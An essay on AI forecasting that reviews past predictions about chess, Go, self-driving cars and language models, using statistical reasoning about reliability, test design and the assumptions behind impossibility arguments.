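David Levy, a Scottish chess master, made a more successful forecast than Simon or Dreyfus. In 1968 he bet McCarthy and the British AI researcher Donald Michie that no program would beat him in a match within ten years, and Papert later joined the bet against him. In 1978 Levy won the deciding match against Chess 4.7, one of the strongest programs of the time, although the program won one game and drew another. In 1984 he beat Cray Blitz, the reigning computer champion, by four games to none. Five years later he lost by the same score to Deep Thought, a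 program built by graduate students at Carnegie Mellon University.

Levy judged that the programs of 1968 were too far behind him to catch up in ten years, which required no theory of what computers can never do. He named a date and an opponent, so everyone could tell whether he was right. His victory in 1978 was no reason to extend the forecast by another ten years, and even his winning every game in 1984 would have been a poor basis for predicting the 1989 result.

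### Deep Blue

Simon's chess programs imitated the selective search of human players. According to IEEE Computer Society's *Herbert A. Simon*, Deep Thought instead used massive computing power to make up for a lack of chess knowledge. IBM hired Deep Thought's developers to build a successor, Deep Blue, which lost to world champion Garry Kasparov in 1996 and beat him 3½–2½ in May 1997.

Deep Blue could examine about 200 million positions a second, using 480 chips designed for chess. It searched sequences of moves and replies, usually to a depth of about twelve moves counting both sides, and much further where one side was forcing the play. It then scored the position at the end of each sequence with a formula covering some 8,000 features, such as the number of pieces and the safety of the king. The team set the weights of these features largely by hand, with advice from grandmasters. The program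 worked back from the scores, assuming that each side would choose its best move.

This kind of search can skip any branch that cannot affect the choice of move. For instance, once it finds a reply that makes a move worse than an alternative, it can skip the other replies to that move. With 30 legal moves per turn and a depth of six, this can reduce 729 million final positions to about 54,000 in the best case, without changing the answer. Dreyfus had thought that a program must either consider too many positions or discard good moves. The number of positions still grows exponentially with depth, but much more slowly, and special hardware provided the rest of the speed needed.

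Deep Blue's chips and scoring formula worked only for chess. Its search method works for other games, but it needs exact rules and a quick way to tell who is ahead. Translation has no rules that generate every acceptable sentence, and in 1997 nobody could write a formula that scored a half-finished translation the way Deep Blue scored a position in the middle of a game.

In *Gödel, Escher, Bach* (1979), the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter speculated that no program that only played chess would ever beat everyone. He thought any program that could do so would have general intelligence, and might refuse a game because it was bored with chess and preferred to talk about poetry. If he had been right, a machine champion would have been proof of general intelligence, but Deep Blue showed that he was wrong. Hofstadter had already conceded this in 1996, after the machine won its first game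 against Kasparov. He told the *New York Times* that he used to think chess required thought and now realised that it didn't. He and Simon had disagreed about how soon a machine would become champion, but both had expected it to think somewhat like a person.

### Go

After the 1997 match, the astrophysicist Piet Hut told the *New York Times* that it might be a hundred years or even longer before a computer beat humans at Go. He noted that a reasonably intelligent beginner could beat every existing program after a few months.

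Go players take turns placing stones on a 19-by-19 grid and try to surround territory. A typical position has about 250 legal moves, so looking four moves ahead means considering nearly four billion sequences, compared with 810,000 in chess. The lack of a good scoring formula was a worse problem, because searching deeper doesn't help much if the program cannot judge the positions it reaches. Counting the pieces gives a rough idea of who is ahead in chess, but in Go the value of a group of stones depends on whether it will survive, and that may depend on a fight on the other side of the board dozens of moves later.

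Hut was right that Deep Blue's approach would not work, but his forecast also depended on nobody finding another. Starting in 2006, programs judged a position by playing many partly random games from it to the end and counting the wins, so they didn't need a formula to evaluate it. They reached the level of strong amateurs. In 2014 Rémi Coulom, a pioneer of the technique, guessed that beating the best professionals might take another ten years. In March 2016 AlphaGo, from Google's laboratory DeepMind, defeated Lee Sedol, one of the best players in the world, by four games to one. Coulom knew the field far better than Hut, but his estimate was still about five times too long.

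AlphaGo combined search with two neural networks. The first suggested moves worth considering. DeepMind trained it to predict the moves of strong human players from about 30 million positions, then improved it by having it play against versions of itself. The second network learned from the results of such games to estimate the probability of winning from a given position. The search looked ahead along the suggested moves and compared them using these estimates and quick simulated games.

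This is close to what Dreyfus said Go required. The first network zeroes in, the search counts out, and no programmer had to list the features that make a move promising. Dreyfus was right that counting out would not be enough for Go, but wrong that the rest would take an entirely different sort of computer.

AlphaZero, which DeepMind presented in 2017, learned without any human games. It started with the rules and random play, and improved by playing itself. The same procedure produced superhuman programs for Go, chess and the Japanese game shogi. In chess, AlphaZero beat Stockfish, a leading program of the older type, while examining about 60,000 positions a second to Stockfish's 60 million. Success at three games with one procedure is better evidence of generality than Deep Blue's success at one. But DeepMind trained a separate network for each game, and the one that had mastered Go could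 not play chess.

Even within Go, the skill had gaps. Researchers trained an opponent to look for weaknesses in KataGo, a program built on the same principles. The opponent learned to encircle groups of stones in a way that KataGo failed to recognise as dangerous. In 2023, an amateur who had studied this tactic won 14 of 15 games against a top program.

### How far the methods reached

Self-play needs an environment in which a computer can practise millions of times, and an automatic way to tell success from failure. Games have both, and so does formal mathematics, where a program can check every step of a proof. DeepMind's AlphaProof combined AlphaZero's learning method with a language model and solved three of the six problems at the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, though it took up to three days on some.

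General-purpose language models were first trained to predict human text. Developers later made trial-and-error learning like AlphaGo's central to their training, rewarding models for correct answers to mathematical and programming problems that a computer could check. The Chinese developer DeepSeek reported in 2025 that it had also tried a search modelled on AlphaGo's while developing its reasoning model R1, but ran into trouble because text has far more possible continuations than chess and because it is hard to train a network that reliably scores half-finished answers. R1 did learn to reason better from rewards for correct final answers. Someone who concluded in 2016 that learning from rewards would matter well beyond Go was right, but they could not have known from AlphaGo's victory alone that its search would be so much harder to apply to language.

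## Self-driving cars

AlphaGo could lose millions of practice games without harming anyone, but a car that learns on public roads can injure people when it makes a mistake. Many of the situations the car needs to learn about are also rare.

### From the desert to the city

In 2004 DARPA, the US Defense Department's research agency, offered $1 million to the team whose driverless vehicle completed a 150-mile route through the Mojave Desert fastest. No vehicle finished. The best, from Carnegie Mellon University, covered 7.32 miles, about 5% of the route. This failure was a poor guide to how soon vehicles would succeed at desert driving. In October 2005 five vehicles completed a 132-mile course, and all but one of the 23 finalists got further than the previous year's best. Stanford's car, Stanley, won in just under seven hours.

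The third race, in November 2007, moved to the streets of a closed air force base. The cars had to cover about 60 miles while obeying traffic rules among other moving vehicles. Six of the eleven cars finished, and Carnegie Mellon won. But there were no pedestrians or traffic lights, and the human-driven cars had professional drivers.

Google hired leading members of the Stanford and Carnegie Mellon teams and started its own project in 2009. By the end of 2010, its cars had completed, with a safety driver, ten 100-mile routes in California that the team had picked for their difficulty. Chris Urmson, who later ran the project, said in a 2015 talk that his 11-year-old son would be old enough for a driving licence in four and a half years, and that his team was committed to making sure the boy wouldn't need one. Other companies also gave dates.

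| Company and date | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Ford, August 2016 | Cars without steering wheels or pedals in ride-hailing fleets by 2021 | Argo AI, the developer Ford had backed, closed in 2022 |
| Lyft, September 2016 | Most Lyft rides in self-driving cars within five years | Lyft sold its self-driving division in 2021 |
| Tesla, October 2016 | A car drives itself from Los Angeles to New York by the end of 2017 | No such drive by the deadline |
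| General Motors, November 2017 | Robotaxis in large cities in 2019 | GM stopped funding its robotaxi company, Cruise, in 2024 |
| Tesla, April 2019 | More than a million robotaxis on the road in 2020 | First paid rides in June 2025, with an employee in the passenger seat |

The roboticist Rodney Brooks, who published predictions with specific dates in January 2018, expected much slower progress. Waymo, the company that grew out of Google's project, opened a driverless service to the general public in part of the Phoenix area in October 2020, thirteen years after the last DARPA race.

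The forecasters had made a different mistake from Dostert's in 1954. His six translation rules did not lead to working machine translation, whereas much of the technology that won the DARPA races, including laser sensors, detailed maps and methods for combining uncertain measurements, went into the driverless cars that now carry passengers. The races were evidence that driverless cars would come, but poor evidence of when.

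### Where the cars drive in late 2026

Waymo gave about 50,000 paid rides a week in May 2024 and now gives more than 500,000, according to UA.News' *Waymo opens robotaxi access to teens in six US cities*. It has about 4,000 cars in 15 metropolitan areas. In 2018, it announced plans for up to 20,000 cars of a single model, enough for a million trips a day. It now provides about 7% of that number. In California, it completed 1,528,823 driverless rides in September, but Hubbard (2026) notes in *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* that its cars drive nearly half their miles there without a passenger.

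By the end of June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles with no human driver in the five areas covered by its safety data. Waymo reports that they had 82% fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have had over the same distance in those areas, and 95% fewer crashes with serious injuries or deaths (about 3 instead of about 58). The reduction in injury crashes has been stable. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026), a study of crash types, cites an earlier comparison that found an 80% reduction after 7.1 million miles.

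These are the company's own calculations, but the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research body funded by insurers, also found a large difference. Over about 50 million miles, it counted 1.28 crashes per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for human drivers, as TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) reports. In Austin, however, the institute found that Waymo's crash rate was 4% higher than that of human drivers, according to Clubic's *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles parcourus*.

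A low crash rate doesn't show that a car can drive wherever a person can, because a car can avoid crashes by not driving in difficult conditions. Waymo's comparison excludes freeways and covers only cities that don't get much snow. Its cars can also signal a remote employee for advice in situations the software has trouble handling. According to Infobae's *Los carros Waymo sin conductor de Google lograron 82% menos accidentes* (2026), Phil Koopman, a vehicle safety specialist at Carnegie Mellon, objects that overall safety figures can serve as public relations that plays down unusual situations, traffic jams and minor incidents.

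Freeways illustrate his point. Waymo began carrying passengers on California's freeways in November 2025, stopped in May 2026 after its cars drove into construction zones, and resumed in July, according to Engadget's *Waymo is pausing all freeway rides*. On 5 November 2026, three of its cars entered a closed work zone near Burlingame. Potter (2026), in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*, describes how another tried the next day to pass highway patrol cars that were deliberately slowing traffic, and an officer had to swerve in front of it. California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred the company from the state's freeways on 11 November. Waymo then suspended freeway rides in its other markets too, limiting rides in all 15 areas to surface streets.

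Tesla is further behind. It has started offering rides in Austin in the Cybercab, a car designed without a steering wheel, and federal regulators opened an investigation one day after the launch, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways* (2026). In China, Baidu reported in late 2025 that its Apollo Go service had given more than 250,000 driverless rides in a week. The smaller companies Pony.ai and WeRide also carry passengers without drivers. These services, too, operate only in approved areas of certain cities.

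### Why the last part takes longest

Andrej Karpathy, who led Tesla's self-driving work from 2017 to 2022, describes progress as a "march of nines". In an October 2025 interview, he said a demonstration that works 90% of the time has only the first nine, and that each further nine (99%, then 99.9%, and so on) takes about the same amount of work. He thought Tesla had got through two or three nines in his five years there.

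Safe driving requires many nines of reliability. At 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, the American rate that safety researchers have often used as a standard, the chance of driving a mile without a death is about 99.9999989%, or almost eight nines. A car that caused a death every 10,000 miles on average would be about 9,000 times as dangerous, but it would still have a 98.7% chance of covering the 132 miles of the 2005 race without killing anyone. A perfectly safe car would have a 100% chance, so a run of that length without a death favours the perfectly safe car by a likelihood ratio of only about 1.01.

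A driving examiner can reasonably give a teenager a licence after a short drive, because people who can handle ordinary traffic can usually also work out what to do at a flooded street or behind a stopped school bus. Waymo's cars, however, had handled ordinary traffic for years before the company recalled them for passing school buses with flashing lights. Waymo also suspended service in Georgia and Texas because cars were entering flooded streets. CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents* lists both among several such failures.

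Koopman has explained since 2018 why such surprises continue for so long. Their frequencies have a heavy tail, meaning that each kind of surprise is rare, but there are so many kinds that together they remain common. Suppose two fleets each meet a surprise once every 1,000 miles, and engineers fix each kind of problem the first time it occurs. The first fleet faces only 10 kinds, each occurring once every 10,000 miles. After 100,000 miles it has almost certainly met them all, and the surprises stop. The second fleet faces 10,000 kinds, each occurring once every 10 million miles. After the same distance, engineers have fixed only about 100 of them, so the rate of surprises has fallen by only 1%.

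Real roads produce both common and rare kinds of surprise. Developers fix the common ones early, which makes progress look fast, and then have to drive further and further to find the rest. If the second most common kind occurs a quarter as often as the first, the third a ninth as often, and so on, halving the rate of surprises takes about four times as much driving. Each nine can therefore take the same amount of work, as Karpathy says, but many more miles than the one before. Simulation reduces the need for road miles because engineers can replay a rare event thousands of times with small changes, but someone has to encounter the event or think of it first.

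A crash in San Francisco in October 2023 shows how specific these events can be. A human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise robotaxi, which braked but ran over her. The robotaxi then misclassified the collision and tried to pull over, which is sensible after most collisions but in this case dragged her about 20 feet. California suspended Cruise's driverless permits within weeks. Bar-Hillel could name the main obstacle to machine translation, but nobody could have listed every situation like this one in advance.

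### How many miles are enough

Finding the problems is one task, and proving that few are left is another. In *Driving to Safety* (2016), Kalra and Paddock of the RAND Corporation calculated how far a fleet would have to drive to show that it kills people no more often than human drivers do. If the true rate is r deaths per mile, the probability of driving n miles without a death is

(1 − r)ⁿ ≈ e^(−rn)

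At a rate of r deaths per mile, the probability of driving n miles without a death falls to 5% when rn is about 3. After n miles without a death, we can say with 95% confidence that the rate is below 3/n, because a higher rate would have produced at least one death more than 95% of the time. Setting 3/n equal to the human rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles gives n = 275 million miles. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need 12.5 years to cover that distance. The human rate also changes. *Risk Assessment of Autonomous Driving* (2026) gives a range of about 1.1 to 1.4 deaths per 100 million miles since 2014, and at 1.4 about 214 million miles would be enough.

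Waymo's 271.3 million miles almost reach the larger figure, but they include at least one death. In January 2025 a speeding driver in San Francisco hit a group of stopped cars, one of them an empty Waymo, and a person died. The Waymo was not to blame, but a fair comparison has to include such crashes because the statistics for human drivers include them. A single death raises the upper bound from 3/n to about 4.7/n, which for Waymo would be about 1.7 per 100 million miles, above the human rate. The company says it hasn't driven far enough for a separate result on deaths. Its evidence on injuries is much stronger because injuries are more common.

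Ruling out a high death rate is also easier than measuring the actual rate. Kalra and Paddock found that a fleet would need to drive 8.8 billion miles, with about 96 expected deaths, to estimate a rate close to that of human drivers to within 20%. Waymo's total grew by about 50 million miles in the second quarter of 2026, and at that pace 8.8 billion miles would take 44 years. The calculation also assumes that the car stays the same, but developers keep changing the software, and miles driven with an old version are only indirect evidence about a new one.

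### Estimating what has not happened yet

A list of past surprises contains some information about surprises still to come. The Good-Turing estimate, which I. J. Good published in 1953 and credited to Alan Turing, gives the probability that the next event will be of a kind nobody has recorded:

probability of a new kind ≈ kinds seen exactly once / all events seen

Suppose a fleet has recorded 200 occasions on which a car needed help. Construction caused 120, badly parked vehicles 50 and emergency vehicles 20. The other 10 each had a cause that occurred only once, such as a mattress in the road or an escaped horse. Each of these 10 events would be new to someone who had seen only the other 199, and none of the remaining 190 would be. The chance that the next event will be of a new kind is therefore about 10/200, or 5%.

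The estimate doesn't require a list of the possible kinds, which makes it attractive for unknown obstacles, but it assumes that the next event comes from the same source as the earlier ones. A record of driving on city streets in Phoenix can't show how likely a new problem is on a freeway or in snow, and a software update may create problems that no earlier version had. Events also need to be roughly independent. If a power cut strands 100 cars at dark traffic lights, counting them as 100 events makes the estimate misleadingly low. The result also depends on how finely people divide the kinds, since "animal in the road" might cover the horse and several earlier dogs. If every recorded kind has occurred at least twice, the estimate is zero, even though new kinds are still possible. The estimate also doesn't measure how serious the new event will be, since a mattress and a pedestrian under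 the car each count as one event.

### Does the real world limit the speed of AI?

Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, generalises from cases like this. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), he and Sayash Kapoor argue that AI will change the economy over decades, as electricity did, partly because systems have to learn from failures in real conditions. Cotra and Narayanan debated this claim in *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?* (April 2025). Developers must wait for the failures to happen, and people may not want to be the test subjects. Narayanan thinks systems can learn to handle unusual cases without programmers always having to write code for each one, but he expects much of that learning to take place in real organisations doing real work. The consequences of errors also matter, which in his view is why AI tools that write research reports worked better at the time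 than those that shop for people.

Ajeya Cotra, then at the grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy, questioned whether so much real-world experience is necessary. If skills transfer well enough, a system could get most of its practice in games, code and simulations, where data is easy to collect. She suggested that ten million attempts at video games might reduce the real-world examples needed to train an AI lawyer from ten million to 10,000. In her view, AI systems lack particular abilities, above all noticing their own mistakes and learning from few examples. She rejected the idea that they are already highly capable and need only years of "grinding out many nines of reliability". A system that acquired the missing abilities could become reliable at many tasks at once.

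She worries that AI companies will develop such a system mainly by using AI for their own research, which would give the public little warning. Narayanan expects the effects outside the companies to be gradual in any case. But he accepts that a long delay is only the most likely outcome, and he names results that would count against his view. The most convincing would be a system that had learned a real-world skill, such as driving, mostly in a laboratory. An agent that could reliably plan a wedding would also impress him, even if it were too slow and expensive to sell.

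The record of driverless cars mostly supports Narayanan's view where driving is concerned. Waymo had used simulation heavily for years, yet its cars still failed at work zones, floods and school buses on real roads, and the freeway fixes of summer 2026 did not last until winter. Waymo's rapid expansion since 2024 is some evidence for Cotra's view, since a company that had to learn each city from scratch could hardly have grown tenfold in two years. But this growth suggests only that driving skill transfers between cities, while her argument depends on transfer between very different tasks.

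People are better evidence that the limit isn't fixed. Most learn to drive in some dozens of hours, after a childhood spent learning how the world works, and can steer around a mattress on the road without having seen one there before. A machine that learned as efficiently would need far fewer miles of practice, but no fewer miles to pass Kalra and Paddock's test, which depends on how rare deaths are and not on how the driver learned. That part of the limit applies to any task where serious failures are rare and only real use reveals them, but hardly to tasks where a computer can check an answer in seconds and a wrong one does no harm.

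## Language models and the lists of what they could never do

Driverless cars fail rarely and mostly out of public view, but anyone can type a question into a language model and see it fail. Since about 2019, critics have published long lists of such failures, often adding that models of this kind will never do better. A transcript is enough to prove that one program failed on the day of the test. The claim that a method cannot succeed also covers every larger or better program that might be built the same way, and the claim that no machine can succeed covers every method. Both of these broader claims require a reason to think the failure will last.

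### Three plus five

In *Climbing towards NLU*, the computational linguists Bender and Koller (2020) argued that training a system only to predict text "cannot in principle lead to learning of meaning". By meaning they meant the relation between an expression and what a speaker intends to communicate with it, which usually concerns something outside language. Text contains only the expressions, so in their view a learner cannot work out from it what speakers intend.

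In their best-known illustration, two English speakers are stranded on separate islands and send each other messages through an underwater cable. A very intelligent octopus taps the cable, learns the statistical patterns in the messages, and eventually cuts the cable and answers one islander in the other's place. It manages small talk, and when she describes a catapult for coconuts, it gets by with "Cool idea, great job!" But when a bear chases her and she asks how to make a weapon out of sticks, the octopus can't help, because it has never connected the words with bears or sticks.

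Bender and Koller gave the bear problem to GPT-2, which OpenAI had released in 2019. One of its suggestions was to punch the bear with a stick and run to the store. They also had it complete the phrase "Three plus five equals" five times. Four of the completions gave a number (seven, six, ten and five), all of them wrong. They wrote that the problem was "beyond the current capability of GPT-2, and, we would argue, any pure LM".

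The part about any pure language model was already false when the paper appeared in July 2020. GPT-3, which OpenAI had described in May, had also learned only by predicting text. With some worked examples in the prompt, it scored 100% on two-digit additions, about 80% on three-digit ones and only about 9% on five-digit ones. OpenAI searched the training text for 2,000 of the three-digit additions and found only 17 of them, so GPT-3 had not simply memorised the sums.

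This also weakens Bender and Koller's reply to people who thought the octopus could succeed with enough text. They argued that people constantly say new things, so the octopus would have to memorise infinitely many pairs of messages and responses. But a system that has learned a general procedure doesn't need to store every case, just as it doesn't need to store Bar-Hillel's infinitely many facts.

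Current chatbots also give sensible advice about bears, but this is a less clean test because their developers train them on pictures, human ratings and the results of running programs as well as on text. Bender and Koller accepted that a system might learn meaning from such data.

Correct answers may not settle the separate dispute over whether a model understands. Bender and Koller considered the possibility that programs trained on two languages separately, with no translated sentences, could translate as well as programs trained on translations. They granted that this would seem to contradict their conclusion, but added that it might instead show that accurate translation doesn't require understanding. If every success can be reinterpreted this way, their claim about meaning doesn't help a forecaster predict what models will be able to do.

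### Cranberry juice

In August 2020 the psychologist Gary Marcus and the computer scientist Ernest Davis published a list of GPT-3's mistakes in *GPT-3, Bloviator*. A colleague ran the tests because OpenAI had not given the pair access. In one prompt, you pour a glass of cranberry juice, absentmindedly add a teaspoon of grape juice, can't smell it because you have a cold, and drink it because you are thirsty. GPT-3 continued: "You are now dead." In another test, GPT-3 had a lawyer with stained suit trousers go to court in a bathing suit. Marcus and Davis concluded that GPT-3 "learns correlations between words, and nothing more", and that more data would make its language more fluent but would not produce trustworthy intelligence.

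Today's chatbots answer these questions correctly. Even in 2020, the list was poor evidence for the conclusion about the method. Marcus and Davis explained in their notes on the experiments that they had designed the questions to be difficult and tried them first on a game that ran on a version of GPT-3. They dropped the questions the game answered reasonably and did not record how many there were. The list therefore shows that such failures existed, but not how common they were.

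GPT-3's answers also depended on the wording of the question. Marcus and Davis reported that it got the juice question right when they first explained that some mixtures are dangerous and others fine, and then offered the answers "dangerous" and "safe". Random guessing would get that version right half the time, so one correct answer favours knowledge over guessing by a likelihood ratio of at most 2. They objected that nobody can tell in advance which wording will work. That is a good reason not to rely on GPT-3, but it doesn't show that GPT-3 lacked the knowledge.

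The colleague who ran the tests, Douglas Summers-Stay, compared GPT-3 to an improvising actor who never breaks character. OpenAI had trained it to continue text, and a story in which someone sniffs a drink, smells nothing and swallows it anyway is likely to end badly. So although "You are now dead" is a terrible answer to a question about juice, it is a plausible next line in such a story.

### Eliciting a capability

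Elicitation means getting a system to show an ability it has. In 2022 a group from the University of Tokyo and Google added the sentence "Let's think step by step" to arithmetic word problems. On one set of problems, this raised the accuracy of a version of GPT-3 from 17.7% to 78.7% without any change to the model. Testing it only with the ordinary prompt would have badly underestimated its ability.

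A success under fair conditions shows that a system can do a task, but a failure shows only that it didn't do the task with that prompt, those tools and that limit on answer length. Suppose a capable model fails on a given prompt 60% of the time and an incapable one always fails. One failure is then about 1.7 times as likely if the model is incapable. Ten independent failures are about 165 times as likely, but ten failures on prompts with the same defect provide little more evidence than one.

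The choice of task can have the same effect. In 2020, the philosophers Luciano Floridi and Massimo Chiriatti tested GPT-3 on mathematics, meaning and ethics, and wrote that interpreting it as the beginning of general AI was "merely uninformed science fiction". In *Imitating Imitation*, Blunt objects that their mathematics test targeted calculation, a known weakness. A program that can call a calculator no longer has that weakness, even if its language model is unchanged.

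Successes can also mislead. A tester who already knows the answer and keeps rewording the question until the model gets it right has supplied part of the solution. Testers can guard against both misleading failures and misleading successes by choosing the prompts, tools and scoring before the test, and then using questions that nobody has tried.

### Tables and ravens

Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, doubted language models because of what text leaves out. In a January 2022 interview on the Lex Fridman Podcast, he said that the most intelligent systems "don't have as much common sense as a house cat". He thought the best available way for a machine to learn was to fill in missing parts of its data, but that the data needed to be something like video. His most famous example from that period is that when you push a table, an object on it moves too. He believed that no text in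 the world explained this, and that even a "GPT-5000" would never learn it from text.

He later added a calculation in Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Yann Lecun* (2024). At about 20 megabytes per second, a four-year-old has taken in some 10¹⁵ bytes through the eyes. A language model trains on about 2 × 10¹³ bytes of text, a fiftieth as much, though a person would need 170,000 years to read it. He concluded that most of what we know comes "through our observation and interaction with the real world, not through language".

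Chatbots were answering the question about the table correctly by 2023. Perhaps no text had stated the fact in LeCun's words, but people write about trays, tablecloths and cups on a moving train, and a model that predicts such passages well has learned a good deal about objects resting on other objects. The byte count couldn't have shown that this fact was missing from text, because someone who stares at a wall for a minute takes in over a gigabyte and learns almost nothing. LeCun's calculation is more relevant to physical skills such as clearing the table, which require judgements of force and distance that people seldom write down.

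A similar dispute about pictures led to a bet. The image generators of 2022 often put the right objects in the wrong relations, and some critics took this as a sign that the models could not understand how the parts of a sentence combine. The blogger Scott Alexander bet a reader that a model would get such relations right by June 2025. They agreed on five prompts, including a stained-glass picture of a woman in a library with a raven on her shoulder and a key in the raven's mouth. Alexander would win if, for three of the five prompts, the model got every detail right in at least one of ten attempts.

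In September 2022 Alexander announced that Google's Imagen had already won him the bet, then withdrew the claim when readers disputed the pictures. OpenAI's GPT-4o met the conditions in 2025. Alexander had expected larger models to be enough, but the result doesn't quite confirm this, because OpenAI had also changed the method. Its 2022 generator, DALL-E 2, turned random noise into a picture step by step, while GPT-4o generated pictures with the same network that processed language. The critics may therefore have been right that the old method needed replacing, although they were wrong about how long the failure would last.

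### Stacking blocks

Subbarao Kambhampati's group at Arizona State University ran larger and more careful tests. They used Blocksworld, a planning problem from the early days of AI. A hand moves one block at a time, and the solver has to list the moves that turn one set of stacks into another. The group also used Mystery Blocksworld, which replaces the ordinary words with unrelated ones but keeps the logic the same, so someone who can plan should be able to solve both.

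Valmeekam, Stechly and Kambhampati (2024) reported in *LLMs Still Can't Plan; Can LRMs?* that GPT-4 solved 210 of 600 ordinary problems and almost none of the disguised ones. Even when the prompt explained how to translate the disguise back, it solved only 10% of the disguised problems. They describe what ordinary language models do as approximate retrieval, and they took such results as support for their view that planning "cannot be generally and robustly solved by approximate retrieval alone".

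In September 2024 OpenAI released o1-preview, which it had trained by trial and error to write out long chains of reasoning before answering. The group tested it within a week.

| Test | Best earlier language model | o1-preview |
|---|---|---|
| Blocksworld, 3 to 5 blocks | 62.6% | 97.8% |
| Mystery Blocksworld | 4.3% | 52.8% |
| Blocksworld, 6 to 20 blocks | not reported | 23.6% |
| Recognising that a problem has no solution | generally 0% | 27% |

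The group called o1 a "large reasoning model" and treated it as a new kind of system, so its earlier claim about language models could stand. But the group's best guess was that o1 was a modified GPT-4o with extra training and a procedure for choosing among lines of reasoning. If so, developers had got past the obstacle by adding to the existing method, not abandoning it. Even if "language models can't plan" was true of every model it described, anyone who took it as a forecast that AI planning was far off would have been wrong within months.

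Valmeekam and colleagues also had good grounds for caution. In 54% of the unsolvable cases, o1-preview produced a complete plan that could not work. When they replaced the disguise with random strings, in case the model had seen Mystery Blocksworld in training, its score fell to 37.3%. The same weakness appeared in a planning problem about deliveries, where *Planning in Strawberry Fields* (2024) reports 94% on the ordinary version and 52% on a disguised one. A hundred problems cost $42.12 with o1-preview and $1.80 with GPT-4. Fast Downward, a conventional planning program, solved all 600 on a personal computer in about a quarter of a second each.

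Their tables also show how much the prompt matters. No single prompt would have been fair to both Meta's Llama 3.1 405B and Google's Gemini 1 Pro, because adding one solved example cut Llama's Blocksworld score from 62.6% to 47.3% but raised Gemini's from 0.5% to 11.3%.

In late 2025 another group, Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp, compared newer models with LAMA, a strong conventional planner. GPT-5 solved about as many of the standard problems as LAMA. Disguising the problems still lowered GPT-5's score, but by less than with earlier models.

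### The Illusion of Thinking

*The Illusion of Thinking* (2025), a paper by researchers at Apple, focuses on the decline on longer problems. The researchers gave models four puzzles that could be enlarged step by step, and compared reasoning models with versions that answer directly. On small puzzles, the direct versions did as well or better. On medium ones the reasoning models did better, and on large ones both scored zero. The researchers concluded that reasoning only delays the collapse, and that both types of model face "the same fundamental limitations".

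One of the puzzles was the Tower of Hanoi, in which the player moves a stack of N disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, never placing a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution takes 2ᴺ − 1 moves, and the models had to list all of them. We should expect accuracy on such a test to fall sharply as disks are added, even if a model's skill stays the same. A model that gets each move right 99.9% of the time, independently, has a 77% chance of completing the puzzle with 8 disks (255 moves), 36% with 10 (1,023 moves) and less than 2% with 12 (4,095 moves).

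*Comment on The Illusion of Thinking* (2025) appeared within days. The researcher Alex Lawsen published it with the AI model Claude Opus, which he credited with most of the writing. He later said that he had meant it partly as a joke and that it contained errors, but some of its objections were sound. In the river-crossing puzzle, pairs of people have to cross in a small boat under rules about who may be left with whom. With six or more pairs and a boat that holds three, the puzzle has no solution, yet the Apple researchers marked the models wrong for not finding one. This objection applies only to the larger puzzles, though, and one of the models also failed with three pairs, which takes just 11 moves.

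The objection about output limits is weaker. The Apple researchers allowed 64,000 tokens (short pieces of text) per answer. At roughly ten tokens a move, a 15-disk solution would take over 300,000 tokens, so no model could have written it out. But a 10-disk solution takes only about 10,000, and accuracy had already collapsed at that size. The researchers also found that models wrote less reasoning as the puzzles neared the difficulty at which accuracy collapsed, although the models were well below the token limit.

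*Comment on The Illusion of Thinking* reports that models did well on the Tower of Hanoi with 15 disks when asked for a short program that prints the moves. This shows that they knew the procedure, but many textbooks contain that program, so the result is weak evidence that they could solve an unfamiliar puzzle. The reply argues more convincingly that a solution's length is a poor measure of its difficulty. The Tower of Hanoi takes many moves, each determined by a simple rule, while a river crossing takes few moves but requires a search for the right ones.

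Dellibarda Varela and colleagues repeated the experiments in July 2025. The models solved river crossings with more than 100 pairs when a solution existed. They still failed on the Tower of Hanoi at around 8 disks, even when the researchers let them give the moves in stages, so output limits were not the whole explanation. In November, a team from Cognizant reported a perfect solution for 20 disks, which takes 1,048,575 moves. They gave the rule to a small model without special training in reasoning, asked for one move at a time and chose each move by a vote among several answers.

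The Apple results therefore support only the claim that the reasoning models of early 2025 could not reliably carry out long procedures in a single answer. This matters to anyone who wants a model to do long tasks unsupervised. But it isn't a fundamental limitation of the method, since a weaker model completed a procedure a thousand times longer when other software divided up the work.

### What the theorems assume

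A mathematical proof can show that a method will never work, which no number of failed tests can do. But it applies only to systems that satisfy its assumptions.

The best-known case is *Perceptrons* (1969), by Marvin Minsky and the same Seymour Papert who argued with Dreyfus. A simple perceptron multiplies each input by a weight, adds the results and outputs "yes" if the total exceeds a threshold t. Suppose it should output "yes" only when exactly one of two inputs is on. With both inputs off, the total is 0, so t cannot be negative. Either input alone must bring the total above t, so w₁ > t and w₂ > t. Then w₁ + w₂ > 2t ≥ t, so the perceptron will wrongly output "yes" when both inputs are on, whatever its weights.

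Minsky and Papert proved much more general results of this kind, which remain true but all concern networks with a single layer of adjustable weights. Two layers solve the problem easily, with one unit that detects "at least one", another that detects "both", and a third that subtracts the second from the first. Minsky and Papert offered only an "intuitive judgement" that extending the approach to more layers would be sterile. That judgement was wrong, since today's language models are networks with many layers.

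William Merrill and Ashish Sabharwal have proved limits on the transformers behind today's language models. A transformer has a fixed number of layers, so it can perform only a fixed number of steps in sequence before it produces the next token. If a widely believed conjecture in complexity theory is correct, no transformer can read an arbitrarily long list of swaps among five cups and immediately give their final order.

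The limit changes when the model may write out intermediate steps. It can then write down the order of the cups after each swap, so it has to work out only one swap at a time. In a later paper, Merrill and Sabharwal showed that transformers can solve problems of this kind if the number of written steps may grow in proportion to the length of the list. If the number of steps may grow as any fixed power of the length, transformers can solve exactly the problems that ordinary computers can solve in time that grows the same way. These results show that suitable weights exist, but not that training will find them. Still, someone who had used the first theorem to predict what chatbots would never do would have missed that letting the model write more changes the limit without a new network.

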